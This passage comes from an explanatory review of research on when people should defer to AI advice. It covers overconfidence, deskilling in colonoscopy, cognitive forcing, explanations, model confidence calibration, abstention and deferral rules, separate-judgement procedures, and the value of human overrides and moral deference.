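| Participants with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| People without ChatGPT | 11.6 (for themselves) | 9.5 (people in the earlier study) |

Participants overrated ChatGPT by about as much as they overrated their own work with it. Much of their error may therefore have come from misjudging ChatGPT. Their view of their own ability didn't change. Both before and after the task, they expected to solve 11.6 problems without AI.

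They were also poor at telling which answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. For a typical participant, a randomly chosen right answer would have a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The overall pattern was the same in a second experiment with 452 people, which had its own comparison group without AI and paid participants for judging themselves accurately.

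Fernandes and colleagues found that people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was 0.21, so claimed knowledge accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The researchers call this knowledge AI literacy, but they measured it by asking people to rate themselves, and someone who overrates their understanding of AI may overrate their test score too. Other research also gives reason to doubt such ratings. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that students' ratings of their own AI skills didn't predict how they managed their use of a chatbot in a science task, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found in *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) that self-reported and objective measures don't match. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that real knowledge of AI makes people worse at judging themselves.

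In the researchers' statistical model, the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared when people used ChatGPT. One likely reason is that their scores became so similar. More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, so there was little difference in performance that their self-estimates could fail to reflect.

In Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 300 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. For the second and third events, about half, chosen at random, also saw a plan written by a language model. Seeing these plans made people more confident in the AI. The researchers conclude that it also raised people's confidence in themselves, but this effect was small, and average self-confidence was no higher with advice. The gain seems limited to people who started out unsure. It also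 didn't last. When planning the fourth event alone, people who had seen the AI's plans were no more confident than the others.

The same experiment tested whether people noticed what the AI left out. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each AI plan. People who saw these plans included 18% of the missing steps in their own, while people who worked alone included 25%. But the people who saw the AI plans wrote more complete plans overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for those who worked alone.

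In nine experiments from 2015, Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found that people who search online come to count information on the internet as their own knowledge. Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, found that using Google also made people too optimistic about how much they would know without it. In experiments by Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, people who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain more highly than people who only read the same explanations, so reading alone doesn't explain the effect.

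It is less clear whether using AI makes people overconfident in their own abilities. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI system expressed and stayed high after the system was removed. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no clear sign of this effect in a study of 704 people, who predicted their scores on a six-question test. Those who had practised with AI scored 0.53 points more than they had predicted, and those who had practised without it scored 0.93 points more. Both groups therefore underestimated their scores, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Practising with AI also didn't clearly change how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

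### Doctors who work without the AI again

Someone who judges their ability accurately today may be wrong about it next year if the ability declines. The best-known evidence that AI can cause such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find an adenoma in a larger share of their examinations prevent more cancers.

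Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in the colon in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

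| | Examinations | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who get used to the AI may become less motivated and focused when they work without it. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise.

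But the doctors' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 74% more of the examinations under study in the second period, and the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking for growths. Tired or hurried doctors could have missed more adenomas even if the AI had no effect on them. The study did not include centres that never introduced AI, which could have helped to separate these explanations.

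Regression to the mean may also have contributed. Detection fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand, and by less than four points at the other two. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy points the other way, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on it, calls its findings "a reassuring signal".

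Even if the AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average and were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. If they were just paying less attention, they might recover quickly once they knew about the problem, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

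The figures also matter for judging how much the AI helps. Trials usually compare examinations with and without AI over the same period, and on that comparison the AI appears to raise the share of patients in whom doctors find adenomas by 2.9 percentage points. But even with the AI, that share was lower than before it was introduced. The drop could be due to chance or to the extra workload. If not, part of the AI's apparent benefit in such trials may come from doctors doing worse without it than they used to.

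### Help that teaches nothing

People who use AI from the start may never learn the skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot teaches people to recognise fake news. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

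The chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed with it by an average of 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items straight afterwards, they did 15.3 points worse in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they mistook more fake items for real ones.

People's judgements at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because they came two weeks after the previous conversation with the chatbot. These judgements were 6.8 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, but the difference could be due to chance. The study therefore supports the claim that people learned nothing lasting, but not the stronger claim that they lost an ability they already had. Boredom or tiredness late in each session could explain the larger drop, and the study can't rule this out because it had no group doing the same task without a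 chatbot.

Many participants nevertheless thought they were learning. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as initially doubting the chatbot but later believing it had taught them to spot false information. The reported accuracy figures are averages across all participants, so they don't show that these 18 got worse, but the group as a whole showed no sign of the improvement these 18 described.

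A field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Koch also describes, did include a comparison group. Some of its 994 students practised with a tutor based on GPT-4. Those with an ordinary version of the tutor did 48% better than the comparison group during practice, but 17% worse on a later test without it. A version designed to protect learning did much less harm. The experiment is stronger evidence that AI help can interfere with learning than the fake news study is, but it concerns students acquiring a skill, and an experienced professional might not lose one in the same way.

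### Noticing the machine's mistakes

Losing a skill can also make it harder to notice the loss. To decide when to overrule a machine, people need to recognise its mistakes, and for many tasks this takes the same skill as doing the work themselves. If relying on the machine weakens that skill, they will catch fewer of its mistakes, so they will see less reason to doubt it and may rely on it more. Koch adds that people who judge themselves by the work they produce with AI lose the signal that would show how far their own ability has slipped.

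Suppose a doctor is right in 85 of 100 cases and a program is right in 95. The doctor catches three of the program's five mistakes and never wrongly overrules it, so together they get 98 cases right. After some years of relying on the program, the doctor would get only 70 right alone and would catch only one of the program's five mistakes, so together they would get 96 right. That is still better than either achieved alone, and a small clinic would find it hard to distinguish this two-case drop from bad luck. No one would have measured the 15-point drop in the doctor's own accuracy.

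A hospital can still check people's skill by testing them without the machine, and check the machine by comparing its answers with what later happens to patients. The Polish centres could detect a decline because they switched the AI off on some days. But for some tasks, the test relies on experts to supply the right answers. In the experiment with 227 radiologists, for example, the researchers measured accuracy against the readings of five chest specialists. If specialists also came to rely on the program, their readings would become a less dependable standard for judging it.

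### Does it matter if the machine is always there?

People have often given up skills to machines without much regret. Few office workers could do long division as fast as their grandparents, but they rarely need to. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that when advice is good, thinking less for oneself can be an "efficient division of labor". On this view, losing a skill does little harm as long as the machine stays available and reliable.

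The doctor in the example shows how strong this reply can be. If the program is unavailable for a share *u* of cases, the doctor's overall accuracy after losing skill is:

96 × (1 − u) + 70 × u

This is higher than the original 85 as long as the program is unavailable in less than about 42% of cases. Patients can therefore be better off with a doctor who has lost some skill and has a good program than with a more skilled doctor who has none.

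They would be better off still with a doctor who used the program and kept the skill. Compared with that doctor, the loss in percentage points is:

2 × (1 − u) + 15 × u

If the program is unavailable in 1% of cases, the loss is about 2.1 points, of which only 0.15 comes from the outages. The rest comes from cases where the program was working but the doctor missed its mistakes. The size of that part depends on how often the program errs and whether anyone else catches the errors. A user who can no longer catch a calculator's mistakes loses almost nothing, because calculators make so few.

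The reply also assumes that people do better with the machine than they did before it arrived. In the Polish centres, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before, which is no clear gain to set against a loss of skill. A machine that is reliable now may also become less reliable after a software update or when a clinic starts seeing different patients. A doctor who has lost the skill to notice the change might then have to wait for someone else to measure it.

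## What helps people defer at the right moments?

A remedy can reduce over-reliance just by making people more suspicious of a machine, so researchers also have to count how often people reject good advice.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people must think about a case before accepting the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. The three forcing designs made participants answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion at once or had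 no AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, meals where it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those meals. But it made no clear difference to overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people answered correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so forcing seems to have led them to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. If both effects stayed the same size, forcing would lower overall accuracy with an AI that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

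The more people liked and trusted their version of the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so users may not choose the designs that protect them best. Forcing helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy thinking hard chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For the rest, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

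Forcing doesn't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared designs for AI-assisted writing. Over-reliance was lower with the "Assumptions" design than with the "WhatIf" design, but neither differed clearly from no forcing. Under-reliance didn't differ significantly between any of the designs.

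A warning is simpler than a forced delay. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified images of tissue from fictitious patients with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. They followed fewer of its wrong suggestions when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. In a later experiment, a general warning also gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more errors than people working alone, so removing the AI would have been a better remedy for that task.

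### When explanations help

An explanation can expose a machine's mistake only if the user checks the reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of an explanation. They asked 27 people to find the missing piece in visual patterns. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and they could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation, even though the explanation had not made participants more accurate.

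Explanations can also have opposite effects on the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them which features had led to each recommendation. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which on its own was associated with fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But people who found the AI transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the decision, and these attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on how often people accepted right advice. They randomly assigned the explanations but not the attitudes, so their account of why the effects conflict is less certain than the effects of the explanations themselves.

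The effort of checking explains part of the variation between studies. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports experiments in which people weighed that effort against the benefit of checking. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard to do alone. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people could earn a larger bonus. An explanation therefore helps most when checking it takes much less work than solving the problem.

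Cohen and colleagues found such a case in questions from the American law school admission test. They gave 80 people ten questions each, and the AI answered six of the ten correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
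| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations reduced both kinds of error, and only people who saw them did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. In a separate study of 100 people solving visual puzzles, no form of support was clearly better than the AI's answer alone. Those who saw a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though this difference could be due to chance.

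One likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the wording of a question, but to check a verbal account of a picture, they have to look at the picture and work out the pattern again. The two studies also used different AI systems, and each group had only 20 people. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should match the support to the task and to the evidence users have, instead of looking for one format that always works.

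### How far to trust a machine's confidence

A machine can also give a confidence level with each answer. People could then follow the high-confidence answers and check the rest, as long as confidence is higher for correct answers. In 2026 models, the match between confidence and accuracy varies greatly by model and task.

| Model | Task | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Solving open problems in geometric analysis | 62% | 10% |
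| GPT-5.6 Sol | Answering questions from financial documents | 98% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Answering questions from financial documents | 92% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Naming the author of a text | 15% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Naming the author of a text | 14% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Naming the author of a text | 23% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming the author of a text | 43% | 5% |

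The first row comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), which had the model list conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. Of these, 87 were clearly stated and still open, and the model solved nine. Some overconfidence was likely, because a list of problems that look solvable will include many whose difficulty the model has underestimated. But the model did better on the conjectures it was more confident about, solving 4 of the 17 that it had rated at 75% or higher (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could therefore use the ratings to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

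The financial questions come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), which tested models on 41 questions, three times each. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it rated all 123 of its answers at 90% or higher, including 21 that the test counted as wrong. Lowering every rating to 83% would remove the overconfidence, but, like Ana's constant 70%, it wouldn't help anyone find the mistakes. Claude Fable 5 was right on 95% of the answers it rated at 90% or higher and on 65% of those it rated in the 80s, so a user would know to check the lower-rated answers first. Sánchez later found that the grading program had marked some right answers as wrong, which makes the models look more overconfident than they were.

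Average confidence was closer to accuracy in most of the author-naming results from *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). The models differed more in how often they were confidently wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.4% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

A model's confidence can be useful on one task and nearly worthless on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models on judging an author's age. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was −0.14, so it tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong.

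The best models may be about as good as people at knowing the limits of their knowledge. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and compared their Brier scores, which reward both accuracy and well-judged confidence (lower is better). The two best models scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

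### Learning to correct a machine's confidence

People can learn to correct for a machine that is always too confident if they find out whether its answers were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and learned the result immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots and the AI was "right" half the time, so people could do better than chance only by learning what its confidence meant.

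| AI's confidence | Right judgements, first 10 trials | Right judgements, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

People working with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones, so they had learned to tell the difference rather than just becoming more suspicious. People had much more trouble with reversed confidence. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group got 60% or fewer right, compared with fewer than 15% of people in each of the other groups.

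Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that relates the AI's stated confidence, *c*, to the probability that a person gives it of being right, *v*:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. Both change a little after each result, in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. Someone who has learned that an AI is overconfident might have *b* = −1 and *w* = 1, and would treat a stated 90% as about 77%. When the AI's confidence is reversed, people have to learn a negative *w*, which means trusting an answer less when its rating is higher. Those who failed to learn ended up with *w* near zero and mostly ignored the ratings.

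The AI's confidence in this experiment was an unusually good guide to whether its answers were right, because someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of them correctly. Experience would help much less if the ratings were as uniform as those GPT-5.6 Sol gave its financial answers. Feedback is also slow or missing in much professional work. Where it is available, it can reduce both kinds of error, as feedback and a reward together did in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

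### Letting the machine decline

All these remedies leave people to decide, case by case, whether to defer. A hospital or company can instead set a rule in advance for which cases the machine decides. One option is to have the machine hand a case to a person when its confidence is low.

Chow's rule, from 1970, tells a machine when to do this. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs *c*, the machine should decline whenever its probability of error is greater than *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for a yes-or-no question, where *p* is the probability that the answer is yes:

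- if p > 1 − c, answer yes
- if p < c, answer no
- otherwise, decline.

If declining to answer is a fifth as bad as making an error, the machine should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answer no when it is below 20%, and decline in between. Its estimate only has to fall on the right side of each threshold, so 88% and 96% lead to the same answer.

Even so, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only if the machine has the true probabilities, which is impossible in practice. Suppose a machine always states 98% confidence but is right 83% of the time, and declining to answer is a tenth as bad as an error. The machine will answer every question, because its stated chance of error is only 2%. Since it is wrong 17% of the time, declining every question would be better.

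Some current models are much better than others at declining questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge and measures, among the questions a model doesn't get right, how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of questions right. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, implying that it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions. The most accurate model may therefore not be the best one for someone who will act on an answer without checking it.

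### Sending each case to the better judge

Chow's rule does not account for whether anyone else would do better. A program might be 80% likely to be right on each of two scans, while a radiologist is right on 90% of scans like the first and 60% of scans like the second. Chow's rule would treat both scans alike, although only the first should go to the radiologist.

A method called learning to defer takes the radiologist's accuracy into account. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) gives the ideal rule, which is to send a case to the expert if:

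P(expert is right | case) > P(machine is right | case)

It describes this as a general form of Chow's rule, in which the fixed penalty for declining is equivalent to an expert whose accuracy is known and constant.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so the machine has to learn them from past cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) adds deferring to the expert as an option alongside the usual categories. Training on each past case raises the machine's score for the right category, and also its score for deferring if the expert got that case right. The machine then defers on new cases that resemble those where the expert did well and the right category was hard to predict.

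An expert's time costs something as well. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) deals with a cheap model that can pass a question to a second, more expensive one, and the same reasoning applies to people. Passing a case on is worthwhile if:

P(second judge is right) − P(first judge is right) > cost of asking the second

The harm from choosing the wrong judge to answer is proportional to the difference between the two judges' chances of error. When those chances are close, a wrong choice does little harm, so the program can be useful without perfect estimates.

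In the picture-sorting experiments by Fügener and colleagues, people gained from a program that delegated for them, even though it based its choices only on its own confidence. Learning to defer could do better, but it needs a record of the decisions each expert made without the machine. That record goes out of date if the expert loses skill or learns something new.

Cohen and colleagues tried a simpler rule on the visual puzzles, using the AI's answer when it gave one option a much higher probability than any other and otherwise keeping the person's. The rule would have got 69.5% of answers right, compared with 60.5% when the same people saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers devised it after the experiment, so it still needs testing on new cases.

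### Asking for separate judgements

Another procedure has people give their own answer before they see the machine's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a version they call the hybrid confirmation tree in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

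Berger and colleagues tested this on ten existing datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements of fake videos. They combined the AI's answers with those of people who had worked without it, and compared the results with the answers of people who had received the AI's advice. The combined answers were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

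| | Person with AI advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, so they often relied on the AI too little. The tie-breaker had no first answer to defend and supported the AI far more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. Over all cases, separate judgements were about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. Separate judgements were more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

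The procedure therefore reduces under-reliance but also lets through more of the machine's mistakes. It would be a poor choice where those mistakes are much more harmful than the ones people make. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. People who received advice had no second person to help them, so part of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgements separate.

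If everyone's errors are unrelated and the two people are equally accurate, the procedure gives the right answer with probability:

hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

Here *h* is how often each person is right and *m* is how often the machine is. In the first term, the first person and the machine are both right. In the second, the machine is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong but the machine and the tie-breaker are right. With people who are right 80% of the time and a machine that is right 90% of the time, the result is 92.8%. If the people are right only 60% of the time, it falls to 79.2%, and the machine would do better alone. The procedure beats the machine when:

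[h / (1 − h)]² > m / (1 − m)

If a machine is right 90% of the time, people have to be right more than 75% of the time. Berger and colleagues saw the effect of weak human judges when they also compared separate judgements with the results of people who received advice with explanations. Separate judgements did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people working alone judged correctly only 51% of the time.

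Separate judgements also avoid two problems with advice. Nobody can double-count the evidence that the person and the machine share when combining their answers, although both may still make the same mistake and agree on it. People keep practising the task without the machine's help, which may protect their skill. Scarce experts can act as tie-breakers while less experienced colleagues make the first judgement. In five of the datasets, the least accurate third of people gained 17 points more from working with a highly accurate tie-breaker than from AI advice.

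### When a check is worth making

Many organisations let the machine answer and have a person check the result. For the clerk checking invoices, it was enough to compare the loss a check prevents with its cost, but a checker can also turn right answers into wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, a person should check when:

L × [e × d − (1 − e) × f] > c

Here *e* is the machine's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the checker corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers that the checker overturns. *L* is the cost of an error and *c* is the cost of a check.

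Suppose a machine is wrong in 5% of cases and each error costs 1,000. A check that costs 20 and catches 60% of errors saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30 per case on average, so it is worth making. But if the checker also overturns 2% of the machine's right answers, the new errors cost 0.95 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 19 per case. The check then saves only 11, which is less than its cost of 20. It is worth making only if the checker overturns less than about 1% of right answers.

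The same checker becomes less useful as the machine improves. Once the machine errs in fewer than about 3.2% of cases, the checker creates more errors than they remove. A study that measured only the share of the machine's errors they caught would still report 60%.

Checking can become worthwhile again if the machine tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose its least confident 10% of answers contain half of its errors, so that a quarter of them are wrong. On average, checking one of these answers saves 150 by correcting errors and loses 15 by introducing new ones. The net saving of 135 is well above the 20 that the check costs. Fewer than 3% of the other answers are wrong, so checking them would do more harm than good. The organisation should therefore check only the least confident 10%, unless the law requires a person to review every case.

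The calculation changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In cancer screening, a missed tumour usually does more harm than an unnecessary recall, so a check that catches missed tumours may be worthwhile even if it causes several false alarms for each tumour it finds. To decide whether it is, a hospital has to measure how often both its checkers and the machine are wrong.

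## Where is human judgement indispensable?

If a hospital's staff introduce more errors than they fix when they check a machine's answers, the hospital could drop the check and rely on the machine alone. People who object usually argue that the person has knowledge the machine lacks, that the choice depends on values, that someone has to be accountable for the decision, or that someone has to notice when the machine fails. Each argument needs its own evidence, because a person may be good at one of these jobs and bad at another.

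### The broken leg

In Meehl's 1954 book, a sociologist's equation gives Professor X a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor then reports that Professor X has a broken leg. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that their effect on cinema-going can't be estimated from past cases.

Experts with extra information have rarely predicted better than formulas, but a broken leg is unusually good evidence that someone won't go to the cinema. Anyone can check the leg, and everyone agrees on what it means for the trip. A parole officer's feeling that a prisoner has changed is hard for others to check, and people can disagree about what it means for the risk of reoffending.

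Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. For example, suppose a machine answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person overrides ten of its answers at random. On average, one override corrects a mistake and nine introduce new ones, so accuracy falls to 82%. To improve accuracy, the person has to choose cases where the machine is wrong more than half the time, which is over five times its usual error rate.

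### What happens when people override

Hiring managers seem to do worse when they override a test's ranking of applicants. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into high, middle and low groups, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The test increased the average time that new workers stayed by about 15%, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*. But among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often chose a lower-scoring person over a higher-scoring one hired workers who left sooner.

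Length of stay is only one measure of a good worker, and a manager might knowingly choose someone likely to leave sooner but produce more. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this trade-off at firms that had recorded output per hour. The managers' main duty was to fill vacancies, which also gave them a motive unrelated to inside knowledge.

Judges deciding on bail are harder to assess, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem by comparing judges who are assigned cases largely by chance. These judges see similar defendants but release different shares of them, so researchers can estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. The paper then compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

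"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrode it no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and appeared to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less strongly to striking events. If a court lets every judge override freely, most overrides will be bad, but banning them would also lose the good ones.

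The most favourable evidence for human judgement comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners there decide which reports to investigate, with the help of a program that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault fed the program wrong data, so it displayed wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that screeners had been less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The recalculated score is only an estimate of risk, so the study can't show that any particular override was right for the child.

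*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) later examined four years of decisions at the same hotline. Following the program alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, and the screeners' decisions reduced it to 9%.

The screeners knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so they could check the facts behind the score for themselves. They were more like Meehl's family doctor than a manager who liked an applicant. Good overrides seem to depend on specific, relevant information that the machine lacks or has wrong. An organisation can test this by asking people to record their reason for each override and later checking which reasons went with better results.

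### Questions of value

Even if a screener and a program agreed on every fact, the county would still have to decide how many needless investigations to accept to find one more child in danger. A program can estimate how many needless investigations a given threshold would cause and how many children in danger it would find, but records of past cases can't determine which trade-off is right.

A person doesn't have to decide each case. The county can choose the rate once, in public, and have the program apply it to everyone, which may be fairer than letting each screener use their own. But someone has to choose the rate, and philosophers disagree about whether people should ever defer on a question like that.

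In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but now realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which for Hills includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to work out the answer in similar cases. Without it, she can do the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right.

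In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath treats the oddness of such deference as a puzzle that anyone who believes in moral facts has to explain. If there are moral facts and some people know them better than others, taking those people's word should be as unremarkable as asking a local for directions. McGrath concentrates on cases like Eleanor's, in which the adviser supplies only the moral verdict and no extra facts about farms or animals.

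In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that someone who knows an adviser is more likely to be right, but still acts on their own judgement, exposes others to a greater risk of being wronged. Wanting to understand morality for oneself is a poor excuse for that. The argument is strongest when the stakes are high and there is no time to learn. It doesn't remove Hills's complaint, but it treats understanding as one good among several, which a person may have to give up for other people's sake.

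Enoch's argument works only if people can tell that the adviser is more reliable, and McGrath has pointed out that there is no uncontroversial way to check this on moral questions. The same difficulty arises in choosing between machines. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) compared a language model before and after training to adapt it to human preferences. When ranking the interests of a company's stakeholders, the original version favoured shareholders, while the adapted one favoured customers and employees. Neither was neutral, and a company that hadn't measured this wouldn't know which ranking it had adopted.

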